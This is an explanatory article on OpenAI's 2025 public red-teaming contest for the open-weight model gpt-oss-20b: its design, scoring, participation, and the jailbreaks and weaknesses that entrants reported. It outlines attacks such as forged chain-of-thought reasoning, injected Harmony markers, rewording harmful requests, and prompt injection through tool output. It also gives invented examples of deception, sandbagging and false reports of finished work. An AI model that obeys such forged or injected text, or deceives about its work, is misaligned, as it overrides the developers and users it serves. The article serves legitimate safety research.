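# OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming competition on gpt-oss-20b: design, findings and relevance to closed models

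## What is gpt-oss-20b, and why ask the public to attack it?

gpt-oss-20b is a language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025 together with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Both are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and inspect them. On the same day OpenAI announced a red-teaming contest with a prize fund of $500,000. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others exploit them, and the contest, which ran on the data-science site Kaggle, invited the public to do this to the smaller of the two models. Entrants submitted findings. A finding was one weakness, written up with enough evidence for others to reproduce it.

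OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed. Customers can use them only through the company's own products and its API, the interface through which other programs send requests. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model, partly with the same methods. Much of the interest in the contest therefore concerns transfer, which is when a weakness found in one model also appears in another.

An open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* explained that OpenAI shared the numerical values the models had learned, but not the underlying code and data used to train them. OpenAI released the models after several delays for further safety testing. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people modify the models and build products on them.

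gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters in 24 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Only 3.6 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word), because each layer contains 32 sub-networks called experts and a router picks four of them per token. OpenAI stores the experts' weights at about four bits each, so the download is 12.8 GiB and the model runs in 16 GB of memory. This puts it within reach of an amateur, since Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) lists several consumer graphics cards that can run it, along with the online notebooks of Colab and Kaggle. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters and needs an 80 GB data-centre card.

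gpt-oss-20b reasons well for its size but has poor factual recall. It scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which OpenAI's closed o3 model scored 83.3%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it answered 6.7% correctly and 91.4% incorrectly without web access. Anyone who finds the model stating a falsehood therefore has to show that it wasn't caused by a lack of knowledge before calling it a safety problem.

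### A conversation as the model receives it

gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model: it works through a problem in writing before it answers, and this written working is its chain of thought. The chain of thought, the user's question and everything else in the conversation reach the model as one continuous run of tokens. The Harmony format is the markup that tells the model which stretch came from whom. Special markers open and close each message, and a header names its role. OpenAI, in its guide to the format, lists five roles:

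- system, for settings such as the date and the reasoning effort
- developer, for the instructions of whoever built the application
- user
- assistant, for the model's own output
- tool, for whatever a search engine or other program sends back

Each assistant message also has a channel. The chain of thought goes to "analysis", most calls to outside functions go to "commentary", and the answer meant for the user goes to "final".

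OpenAI trained the models to follow an instruction hierarchy. When instructions from different roles conflict, those from the higher-ranked role take priority. The roles, from highest to lowest, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the developer message forbids the larger model ever to say "5" in any form and tells it to substitute a random decimal between 4 and 5. The user then asks it to count to 5. In the analysis channel, the model notes the conflict and tries out a few wordings. In the final channel, it counts from 1 to 4 and ends on "about 4.9". The user next tries to get the word indirectly by asking what "chive" becomes if "f" replaces "ch". The chain of thought spells out "five" repeatedly and decides to treat the word as banned, and the final answer avoids it and offers 4.73. The model put the developer's rule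 ahead of the user's requests in its final answers but broke the rule freely in its chain of thought. OpenAI remarks that it often does this.

The chive question is a simplified attack, and real ones come in two main kinds. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, usually typed by someone who wants that help. Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model follows as if it came from someone with authority. Suppose the developer in the example had also connected a weather service, and the forecast included an added instruction to say the forbidden number. If the model complied, a stranger would have overruled the developer, and neither the developer nor the user might notice. An injection can be serious even when its content is harmless, because the model has followed an instruction from someone without the authority to give it. Another attack, forged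 reasoning, gets a model to treat outside text as its own chain of thought. This is conceivable because the chain of thought is text in the same stream as everything else.

The Harmony format can mislead testers. Most other models have a single "system" message, but gpt-oss has two ranks, system and developer. Hugging Face's software converts a message labelled "system" into a developer message, so a tester who believes an attack has overridden the system message may have overridden only the lower-ranking developer message. OpenAI also warns that the models do not work correctly without Harmony, so a strange response to malformed markup may result from a fault in the test.

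### How OpenAI trained it, and what it shares with the closed models

OpenAI began safety training by filtering harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the pre-training data. It reused filters from GPT-4o, a closed model released in 2024. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper that accompanied the release, adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The cut seems to have had little effect. After the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b and the closed model o4-mini to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology questions, even though o4-mini's data had not been cut this way.

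OpenAI trained the models to refuse during post-training, using deliberative alignment, a method in which a model learns the company's safety policies and reasons about them in its chain of thought before answering. It also trained the models on examples of conflicting system, developer and user messages, teaching them to follow the higher-ranked message.

Much of this overlaps with the closed reasoning models of 2025. OpenAI describes the reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) as similar to that of o3, and its launch post likens the whole post-training process to o4-mini's. Wallace and colleagues write that the safety stage drew on OpenAI's latest safety algorithms and datasets. The tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini, and the system and developer roles match those in the API. OpenAI doesn't quantify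 the similarity, however, and outsiders can't tell from these documents how much training data the models share, so whether weaknesses transfer has to be tested by experiment.

OpenAI did not directly reward or penalise what either gpt-oss model wrote in its chain of thought, because earlier research had found that models trained under such pressure could learn to hide their reasoning and still misbehave. The chain of thought can therefore contain invented or offensive material, and OpenAI tells developers not to show it to users. But red-teamers can read it to see the reasoning that led up to a failure. Users of the closed models cannot do this. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that ChatGPT and the API show a summary instead, which a second model writes and screens for harmful content.

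### What OpenAI tested before release

OpenAI first tested the models as released and compared their behavior with o4-mini's. Each score below, from the model card, is the share of attempts in which the model behaved as it should.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks, lowest of four content categories | 0.960 | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| Realistic conversations seeking illicit, violent help | 0.744 | 0.817 | 0.845 |
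| User tries to extract the system message | 0.881 | 0.832 | 0.993 |
| User tries to override a system message ("hijacking") | 0.639 | 0.780 | 0.917 |
| User tries to elicit a phrase the system message bans | 0.793 | 0.912 | 0.937 |
| User tries to elicit a phrase the developer message bans | 0.661 | 0.909 | 0.912 |

The small model resists jailbreaks nearly as well as o4-mini but handles conflicts between instructions of different rank much worse. Attackers usually quote the complement of such scores, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal. That rate was about 36% for gpt-oss-20b and 8% for o4-mini in the hijacking test. OpenAI acknowledges the gap and leaves its cause to further research. It says that developers can rely less on a system message to block jailbreaks in gpt-oss than OpenAI can in o4-mini, and that they are free to fine-tune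 the models, or train them further on their own examples.

These numbers call for some caution. Language models graded the refusal and jailbreak tests, and the jailbreaks were already in circulation, so a high score shows resistance to known attacks. In the hijacking test, which OpenAI calls "prompt injection", the attacker is the user. None of the instruction-conflict tests in the model card puts hostile text in a tool's output, even though OpenAI built these models to browse the web and call tools. Tool output ranks lowest in the instruction hierarchy and is the most likely place for a stranger to insert hostile text.

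The other tests measured how dangerous someone could make the model by modifying its weights. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but could not build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools. One round of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained it further in biology, using web browsing and expert data, and in hacking, using 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string.

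OpenAI judged the fine-tuned model against the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed its o3 model below that threshold. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but scored lower on the company's other biology tests. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, then a leading open-weight model.

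Hacking ability barely improved, with gains on professional-level challenges staying within the margin of error. No model solved any of the five simulated networks unaided. The researchers extrapolated that reaching 75% success on the professional challenges would take 367 tries. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

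Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's worst-case capabilities, because their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try putting back the biology documents that had been filtered out. Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations on the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent. The comparison with rival open models is more reliable than it looks, because the team fine-tuned only its own model. This gave gpt-oss an advantage, so a rival that scores as well is at least as capable.

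All of the fine-tuning used a near-final version of the 120b model. OpenAI did not repeat it on gpt-oss-20b, presumably because the weaker model would be no more dangerous. It also left out self-improvement, the framework's third category, because it judged gpt-oss to be far from the threshold. The fine-tuning measured what an expert could add to the model, and the default tests measured known failures. The larger omission was an open-ended search for unknown failures in gpt-oss-20b as people would download it. The model card has no scores for deception, for example. A public contest is one way to run such a search.

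### Why open weights change the stakes

When someone finds a vulnerability in a closed flagship model, OpenAI can retrain the model or repair the system-level safeguards around it (classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, and account bans). A downloaded copy of gpt-oss-20b has none of these safeguards unless the person running it adds them. OpenAI states that it cannot add protections to the models or revoke access after release. Releasing a corrected version would not fix the copies people have already downloaded.

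Paying people to find jailbreaks in gpt-oss-20b does little to stop a determined misuser, who can remove the model's refusals more thoroughly with anti-refusal training. It is more useful to the people at risk from prompt injection, most of whom run the model unmodified and in good faith. They or their suppliers can build defences only against weaknesses they know about. Publishing those weaknesses also informs people who want to attack any copy in circulation. That harm is harder to offset than it would be with a closed model, because a closed model's developer can fix the fault before anyone describes it.

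This permanence is an advantage for research. Two teams that download gpt-oss-20b have exactly the same model and can check each other's experiments for as long as the files exist, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a hosted model between experiments. Anyone with a 16 GB graphics card can check an entrant's claim about gpt-oss-20b in the same way. Researchers can also read the raw chain of thought and examine the internal activity that accompanies a failure. They were still using both gpt-oss models a year later. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) includes them among 15 open-weight models, each tested under three system prompts and, for gpt-oss, at all three levels of reasoning effort.

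## How did the competition work, and what did it reward?

Entrants had three weeks, from 5 August 2025 until just before midnight UTC on 26 August, as Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported at the launch. The judges were to read the entries between 27 August and 11 September and name the winners around 15 September, and the organisers planned an online workshop for 7 October. The results were out by 23 September, when Holistic AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance software, announced that its joint team with University College London was among the winners. Durner recalls in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the workshop opened with talks by D. Sculley, the OpenAI researcher who hosted the contest, and Samuel Marks of the rival lab Anthropic. Fifteen teams then presented their work, including prize-winners and teams that, like Durner, had received an honourable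 mention.

### Teams, files and prizes

A team could have up to five members and enter only once, according to Turkmenportal (2025), a regional news site. Each entry could contain up to five findings. The event listing *Red‑Teaming Challenge* describes the files each team had to submit. The main one was a Kaggle writeup covering the team's strategy, how it discovered the weaknesses, its tools, a threat analysis and lessons learned. The team also uploaded each finding as a separate dataset in JSON, a plain-text data format. Teams could also submit a notebook of runnable code that reproduced the finding and release their tools as open source. Both were optional but could raise the score. Teams had to keep all of this private until the deadline.

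Entrants could not change the weights of gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI had already tested retraining on the larger gpt-oss model, and the ban kept attention on the smaller one in the form people download.

Entrants seem to have understood the rules on access differently. Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, writes that the guidelines required him to use OpenAI's official web page for the model. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, ran the model on their own graphics cards, and Holistic AI's winning team tested it inside a system of agents with tools and memory. Either the requirement did not exist or nobody enforced it. The type of access affects how to read an entry, because someone running the model locally can alter the Harmony markup, write into the chain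 of thought and choose how the model samples its words, while a visitor to a web page controls only the prompt. An ordinary user of a hosted service therefore cannot exploit some of the weaknesses that a local tester finds.

Seven judges from OpenAI and other leading labs picked ten winning entries, each of which received $50,000. Kaggle did not award the points and medals that normally count towards a member's public ranking.

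### The nine topics

OpenAI wanted previously unreported weaknesses and named nine topics of interest. Infosecurity Magazine published short definitions of reward hacking, deception and hidden motivations. The other definitions below follow common usage in AI safety research, and all the examples are invented.

| Topic | What the model does | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Finds a shortcut to a good score without doing the task | Asked for a program that sorts lists, it types in the answers to the five test lists |
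| Deception | States a falsehood knowingly, to achieve a goal | It claims to have checked forty references after checking three |
| Hidden motivations | Pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for | A travel assistant routes every trip through Lisbon and always gives some other reason |
| Sabotage | Deliberately damages work it is supposed to help with | While tidying a recipe collection, it swaps teaspoons for tablespoons on purpose |
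| Inappropriate tool use | Uses a tool in a way the task does not call for | Asked what is on the calendar, it sends invitations to everyone listed |
| Data exfiltration | Sends information out of the place where it belongs | It puts the user's home address into a web search for lampshades |
| Sandbagging | Deliberately performs below its ability | It gets easy sums wrong after reading that high scorers will receive extra work |
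| Evaluation awareness | Recognises that it is being tested | It remarks in its chain of thought that a question about two trains looks like an exam |
| Chain-of-thought issues | Writes reasoning that leaves out what led to the answer | It picks the option the user hinted at, and its working shows only a calculation |

Most of these topics describe a model that goes wrong without an attacker, and such failures are hard to prove. An entrant who reports deception, sabotage, sandbagging or hidden motivations has to show that the model acted knowingly rather than out of ignorance. The readable chain of thought helps, because ignorance is an unlikely explanation when the right answer appears there and a wrong one appears in the reply. But the chain of thought isn't conclusive evidence, since it may omit whatever led to the answer, which is why chain-of-thought issues are a separate topic.

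Jailbreaks and prompt injection, which OpenAI had measured before release, do not appear on the list under those names. The list seems to have worked as a set of suggestions, since entrants submitted jailbreaks anyway and were not penalized for it. An entry on getting past safeguards that depend on the model's reasoning finished in the top 20, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a Munich machine-learning centre.

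### How the judges scored an entry

The judges marked on five axes:

- severity: how bad the harm could be
- breadth: how many people or situations it could affect
- novelty: whether anyone had described the weakness before
- reproducibility: whether others get the same result from the evidence supplied
- methodological insight: whether other researchers can learn from the way the team found it

Clear writing and shared code earned extra marks.

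Take an invented finding. A team connects gpt-oss-20b to a household calendar and asks it to free up Thursday. In 18 of 20 trials the model deletes Thursday's appointments and then tells the user that it moved them to Friday. This falls under inappropriate tool use and possibly deception. On a ten-point scale, a judge might mark it like this:

| Axis | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4 | Missed appointments are a nuisance, and a backup restores them |
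| Breadth | 6 | The same fault would probably affect email folders and to-do lists |
| Novelty | 5 | Other models have claimed work they did not do, but nobody had reported this trigger |
| Reproducibility | 9 | The team supplies its script, its settings and all 20 transcripts |
| Methodological insight | 3 | The team wrote 20 requests by hand |

The team could raise the last mark by writing a program that flags every mismatch between the record of tool calls and the model's final answer. Other researchers could run the program on any model that uses tools. Publishing it would also earn the extra credit for code.

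If the judges simply added the marks, the calendar finding would score 27 out of 50. Infosecurity Magazine lists the criteria without weights or a formula, and the choice of formula can change the order of the entries. Suppose a rival team reports a failure that it saw once and could not repeat, and a judge gives it 9 for severity, 4 for breadth, 9 for novelty, 1 for reproducibility and 5 for insight. Its marks add up to 28, which beats the calendar finding by a point. Multiplied together, they come to 1,620 against 3,240, and the calendar finding wins. A judge who believes that an unrepeatable result is worth very little would want something like multiplication, or a minimum mark for reproducibility. The judges would also have to choose how to combine five findings into one score for the entry. An average would penalise a team for adding a weak fifth finding to four good ones, whereas a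 total would encourage teams to fill every slot.

The marks are also debatable. Inuwa-Dutse, of the University of Huddersfield, tested the model in Hausa, a West African language with over 100 million speakers, and gave his own work 8 for severity, 7 for breadth, 6 for novelty and 8 for reproducibility. His most serious result was that the model described an insecticide and a rat poison, under their local names, as fit to eat. In a survey of 61 people, 98% recognised the two products as toxic.

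A judge might well have marked this differently. In the excerpts that Inuwa-Dutse prints, the model misreads the name of the rat poison as a locust and the name of the insecticide as the leaves of a tree, then praises the locust and the leaves. The error is dangerous to a reader who knows what the words mean, so a high severity mark is defensible. But it looks more like a gap in Hausa vocabulary than a lapse in safety training, and OpenAI had said that it trained the models on mostly English text. That would lower the novelty mark. On reproducibility, Inuwa-Dutse reports that the results were fully consistent across runs but doesn't say how many runs there were.

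### How many took part, and what were the odds?

The counts of entries differ by a factor of about three. One participant's saved copy of the Kaggle page shows 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions. MCML reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries, and Durner and Holistic AI also put the submissions above 600.

The most likely explanation is that the participant saved the page before the deadline. Between the two counts, the number of participants grew by about 6% while the number of submissions almost tripled, which fits most people joining early and submitting just before the deadline. The dates on the pages can't confirm this, because MCML's announcement is dated 27 August, the first day of judging, but reports a ranking that the judges could hardly have reached by then. More than 600 submissions is the better figure for the final total, since three later accounts agree on it,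 including one from a winner and one from a team with an honourable mention.

The number of participants is a poor guide to how many people attacked the model. Teams had at most five people, so the 600 entries represent between 600 and 3,000 people. That means between about half and 90% of the 5,900 participants submitted nothing. Some of them may have tested the model and found nothing worth reporting, while others probably signed up only to look.

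With ten prizes for 600 entries, the average team had a 1 in 60 chance of winning. The prize fund averaged $833 per entry, or $167 per finding if every entry had contained the full five. On the earlier count of 207 entries, the chance would have been about 1 in 21 and the average $2,415, so anyone relying on the page at that point would have overestimated their prospects nearly threefold.

For a team of five, $833 is $167 a person for up to three weeks of work. OpenAI got a good deal. It received more than 600 written reports for half a million dollars, and the judges, who came from the leading labs, volunteered their time, according to Durner. He acknowledges that the odds of winning were slim and thinks many entrants took part because they believed no single group could handle AI safety alone. Some teams, such as university groups and companies selling safety products, also stood to gain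 from publicity.

### What the design encouraged

The prize money favoured gambles, because the top ten entries all earned the same amount and the rest earned nothing. A team might have had to choose between two projects. A careful measurement of a known kind of failure would reliably place around sixtieth of 600, which is respectable but wins no money. A search for something startling would have a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the top ten and would otherwise produce very little, but it would win $2,500 on average. Teams outside the top ten could still receive an honourable mention and a place at the workshop, which have some value to a researcher.

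OpenAI may have wanted teams to look for surprising failures, since its own tests had covered the known attacks. But this makes the entries less useful as a description of the model, because a collection of surprising failures found by hundreds of teams is little evidence of how often gpt-oss-20b fails in ordinary use.

None of the five axes measures how often a weakness appears in everyday use. The closest is reproducibility, which concerns whether a weakness reappears under the same conditions. A prompt that nobody would type in real life can earn full marks for reproducibility if it produces a bad answer every time. A fault that ruins one everyday conversation in fifty would be hard to demonstrate, and it would also lose marks for novelty if researchers had already seen it in other models.

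Novelty was also hard to define. Almost nothing about gpt-oss-20b was on record on 5 August, so nearly every failure was new if only earlier reports on that model counted. Many of the obvious failures were already known if reports on any language model counted. The record also grew during the contest. Lin and colleagues found three attacks on the model that people had described on X, Reddit and a research blog, and used them as the baseline their own attacks had to beat.

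Entries were private, so teams were likely to duplicate each other's work, and several could spend their three weeks on the same weakness. Privacy protected each team's claim to be first. The duplication was also useful, because a weakness that five teams find independently is probably easy to find, and attackers will probably find it too. An organiser could see these duplicates in the full set of entries, but the five axes gave no credit for them.

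Entrants had more reason to describe a weakness than to fix it. The required writeup had no section for a remedy, none of the judging axes rewarded one, and the ban on changing the weights prevented teams from showing that further training would fix the weakness. A team could still test a filter placed around the model, but this would earn no marks unless a judge counted the filter as insight or useful code. Inuwa-Dutse ends with recommendations, including safety data in languages with little training text, but tests none of them. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody else makes the repairs. It is less clear who would do that for an open-weight model, since OpenAI cannot correct the copies already in use.

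Three weeks is long for a red-teaming exercise but short for research. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the time allowed usually ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Lin and colleagues say that they ran out of time to complete one of their evaluations. They also noticed that the number of prompts the model processed at once and the date in its system message seemed to make it more likely to get stuck in a loop, but they had no time to investigate either. To compare their work with another group's attack, they asked that group for its code, heard nothing before the deadline and built their own version from a blog post. Durner was still preparing a longer report to clarify and extend his entry after the contest had ended. A deadline like this suits a team that already has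 tools it can use on a new model.

The judges had even less time, with 16 days to assess more than 600 entries. If the seven judges divided the entries equally, each had about 86 to read, or about five a day including weekends, with up to five findings in each entry. If every judge read every entry, the rate was about 38 a day. Helpers may have sorted the entries first, and judges could dismiss weak ones quickly, but the volunteer judges still could have rerun the experiments for only a small fraction of the entries. For the rest, they must have based the reproducibility mark on whether the code was there, the settings were complete and the account was clear. Polished presentation therefore probably counted for more than the marks set aside for clarity.

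### Weedon's criticism and the case for many testers

Jen Weedon, a former head of red teaming at the games company Niantic, published a critique in Tech Policy Press two days after the launch, so she was judging the design and not the results. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, praises OpenAI for inviting outsiders in. She then asks who decides what counts as evidence and which risks deserve attention. (She describes both gpt-oss models as targets, though only the smaller one was, but nothing in her argument depends on it.)

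Weedon's first complaint is about the emphasis on novelty. OpenAI asked for undiscovered vulnerabilities without stating which ones it already knew about or what it had done about them. The topics also left out harms that safety teams at internet companies deal with daily, such as sexual images of children, misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Weedon also points out that the nine topics are mostly mechanisms, such as reward hacking, that may or may not hurt anybody. She contrasts this interest in hypothetical failures and determined attackers with harm that is already happening, and adds that such exercises can neglect basic limitations, such as models' poorer performance in some languages.

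The scoring supports Weedon on this last point. Inuwa-Dutse's finding concerned the kind of language gap she had in mind, and he gave himself his lowest mark for novelty. The rules did not exclude him, and severity and breadth gave some weight to harm, but a team choosing its subject to score well would have had reason to avoid a well-known problem. OpenAI could answer that it doesn't need a contest to learn about known harms, because standard tests exist for them. That is partly fair, but a longer list of known problems does not answer Weedon's objection that such problems can stay unsolved while attention and money go to finding new ones.

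She also wants a public account of how OpenAI weighs the views of different groups, which risks it chooses to reduce and why, and whether the reported findings lead to changes or only to documentation. Without that account, she argues, outsiders can't tell real safety work from "accountability theater".

The organisers argued in the contest materials, which Weedon quotes, that looking for subtle or deeply hidden weaknesses "benefits from thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles", and that each discovery can become a reusable test. If one team has a probability *p* of noticing a particular weakness, the probability that at least one of *n* independent teams notices it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.5%, a single team will almost certainly miss the weakness, but 600 teams have a 95% chance of catching it, and no company could hire that many separate red teams for $500,000.

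The formula assumes independent teams, but these teams had read the same topic list, the same scoring axes and probably the same posts about early attacks. Where these led every team away from a type of harm, *p* was close to zero for all of them, and adding teams would not have helped much. Feffer and colleagues argue more generally that the coverage of risks in such an exercise is "a design decision rather than a discovery", because the instructions limit which harms the testers can find.

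To support this, they took the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. One language model then attacked five open-weight models under each version, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Only the instructions and the target model varied. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions were either very general or very specific about the harm than when they fell in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions defined the harm.

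OpenAI's list of topics arguably falls in that less productive middle, because it names classes of failure such as sabotage but no particular cases. The experiment does not establish that a different list would have produced better entries. Its attackers were machines, and they did not choose their own targets as Kaggle's entrants did. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the texts' other differences. The researchers also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of weakness a crowd discovers, and they did not vary prizes. The result does show that wording alone can change what a red-teaming exercise finds, and Kaggle's entrants had $50,000 prizes as a further reason to follow the wording closely.

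## Which entries won, and what weaknesses did participants report?

Only the joint team from Holistic AI and University College London (UCL) is certain to be among the ten prize-winners. Its paper, *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025), compared attacks on the standalone gpt-oss-20b model with attacks on the same model working as an agent that planned steps, called tools and acted on the results.

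The other awards are less certain. MCML announced that an entry from Shuo Chen's team in Munich had placed in the top 20. Durner also congratulates a "Top 20", which suggests ten prizes and about ten honourable mentions. Chen's team probably received an honourable mention, since it would presumably have said so if it had won $50,000. The team appears to have expanded its entry after the contest into *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025), which presents four ways of defeating refusals that depend on the model's reasoning. Durner names a forged-reasoning entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui as his favourite but does not say what it won. Lin and colleagues, of Northeastern University, mention no award in their report.

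| Team | Title of entry | Kind of weakness | Award | Published account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wicaksono and colleagues (Holistic AI and UCL) | Mind the Gap | Failures of the model as an agent | Top ten, $50,000 | Paper with the same title |
| Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui | Policy over Values | Forged reasoning | Not confirmed | Kaggle writeup with code |
| Chen and colleagues | Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails | Skipping or steering the safety reasoning | Top 20; exact award not confirmed | Paper, *Strong but Brittle* |
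| Durner | Not confirmed | Weak instruction hierarchy, leaks of retrieved text, test-dependent behaviour | Honourable mention | Blog posts; longer report announced |
| Lin and colleagues | Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More | Five failures of reasoning and agent behaviour | Not confirmed | Report with the same title |

This table omits at least six of the ten winners. It includes only teams that publicised their work, which companies selling products and academics who need papers are more likely to do than hobbyists. These teams' reports are good evidence that particular weaknesses exist, but they are not a representative sample of what the 600 teams found.

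### How the model handled ordinary harmful requests

gpt-oss-20b refused nearly all harmful requests that came without an attack. Chen and colleagues drew 1,883 such requests from five standard collections, and the success rate of plain requests was close to zero. Lin and colleagues got no harmful answers to 30 plain requests and about three in a larger set of 90.

*Intriguing Properties of gpt-oss Jailbreaks* (2025), a blog post by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, the AI security team at the University of Chicago's XLab, also gives a favourable account of the model. The post doesn't mention the competition, so the team may not have taken part. After about 15 hours of attacks, the team judged the model "exceptionally robust" against attackers who can only send it text, even when the text targeted the chain of thought. In some failed attacks, the chain of thought began with a plan to comply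 but ended in a refusal. By writing prompts by hand and retrying, however, the team eventually got an answer to every request it attempted. So a casual misuser will probably succeed with enough patience, though a single attempt will nearly always fail.

Wicaksono and colleagues picked 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and kept the 38 that the model refused when asked directly. That implies that it did not refuse the other 12, or 24%, which seems high. They ran the model at low reasoning effort, which may have weakened its refusals. Some of the 12 answers may also have been harmless, but Wicaksono and colleagues don't describe them.

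Attacks changed the picture, although the size of the change depends heavily on how each team counted.

| Work | Harmful requests | Grader | What counted as success | Highest rate against the model by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wicaksono and colleagues | 38, all refused at first | GPT-4o-mini | Only the top harm score, 10 | 39% |
| Lin and colleagues | 90 | GPT-4o-mini | A harmful answer under StrongREJECT, a published scoring method | 55% |
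| Roe and colleagues | Reworded HarmBench requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Any non-trivial harmful information, even with disclaimers | About 85%, with retries |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,883 | Average of four automatic methods | From the absence of refusal phrases to a harm score above 0.1 out of 1 | Over 90% |

The entry with the strictest definition of success had the lowest success rate, and the two with the loosest definitions had the highest, so the differences partly reflect the scoring. Language models, which make mistakes, did most of the grading. When Roe and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand, they found that the grader had marked harmful material as safe because gpt-oss-20b had added a disclaimer. They concluded that their rate was, if anything, slightly too low. They also said it would have been much lower if they had counted only detailed harmful information without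 caveats. Wicaksono and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to write the attacks and to judge them.

Measured success rates for the same attack can vary widely. Roe and colleagues reported about 85% for their attack, which uses forged reasoning. Lin and colleagues rebuilt it from the blog post and measured 3.3% in one comparison (one success in 30 requests) and 28.4% in another. Their copy may have been worse than the original, but the 85% also includes retries with different wordings, and the Chicago team had eight per request. An attack that works 21% of the time will work at least once in eight independent tries about 85% of the time.

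The Chicago team withheld its code and exact prompts as a precaution. Feffer and colleagues found the same trade-off in their review of earlier exercises, where some teams published their full instructions and others withheld them to prevent misuse. Withholding these details is reasonable for a model that nobody can withdraw after release, but if other researchers fail to reproduce a result, they can't tell whether they copied the attack incorrectly or the original claim was exaggerated.

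A successful jailbreak may also produce useless output. Roe and colleagues found many detailed harmful answers, but when the model agreed to write sexual content, the text often became nonsense. They suspect that OpenAI filtered sexual content out of the training data.

### Failures in the chain of thought

A refusal by gpt-oss-20b depends on its safety reasoning running its course. Chen and colleagues argue that this is a single point of failure. The model learns to recognise the moment when reasoning ends and answering begins, and an attacker can imitate that moment. They tested the idea with four attacks:

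- one makes the model behave as if its safety reasoning were already complete
- one has the same effect but uses text found by automatic search, with none of Harmony's markers in it
- one rewords harmful requests to resemble the harmless ones that models learn not to refuse needlessly
- one supplies forged reasoning that plans the harmful answer

The rewording attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of requests to gpt-oss-20b, depending on the set of requests. Forged plans succeeded on 88% to 92% when the team attacked the model through a hosted service. Three older attacks, run for comparison, mostly scored below 30%. Both new attacks stayed above 85% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The larger gpt-oss-120b was easier to break, and the rewording attack succeeded on 94% to 96% of requests to it. OpenAI's own tests had found the larger model slightly better at resisting known jailbreaks, so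 which model resists better depends on the attack.

The answers were less harmful than those percentages suggest. On one collection, the rewording attack had an 86% success rate but an average harm score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The automatic-search attack succeeded 67% to 75% of the time, with average harm between 0.23 and 0.38. Many of the successes must have been vague or incomplete answers.

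The weakness lies mostly in what the model learned, though misuse of the Harmony format might explain some of it. Chen and colleagues' simplest attack puts Harmony markers in a user's message, where they would never legitimately appear. Filtering out the markers cut the success rate almost to zero, so a careful host can block this version. However, a variant without markers still worked 38% to 50% of the time on one collection. Forged plans succeeded in about 85% of cases despite the same filters, and in 54% when the team instead checked the structure of the model's output.

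Lin and colleagues reached a similar result from another direction. They removed Harmony's markup altogether and got harmful answers to only 2 of 30 requests under normal settings. With forged reasoning added, they got 7. Broken formatting alone did little damage. (They also ran a search tool, Jailbreak Oracle, which looks through many possible continuations of an answer for a harmful one. It found at least one for 73% of the requests in the second test. That figure measures whether the model could produce a harmful answer, and a user who asks once would see far fewer.)

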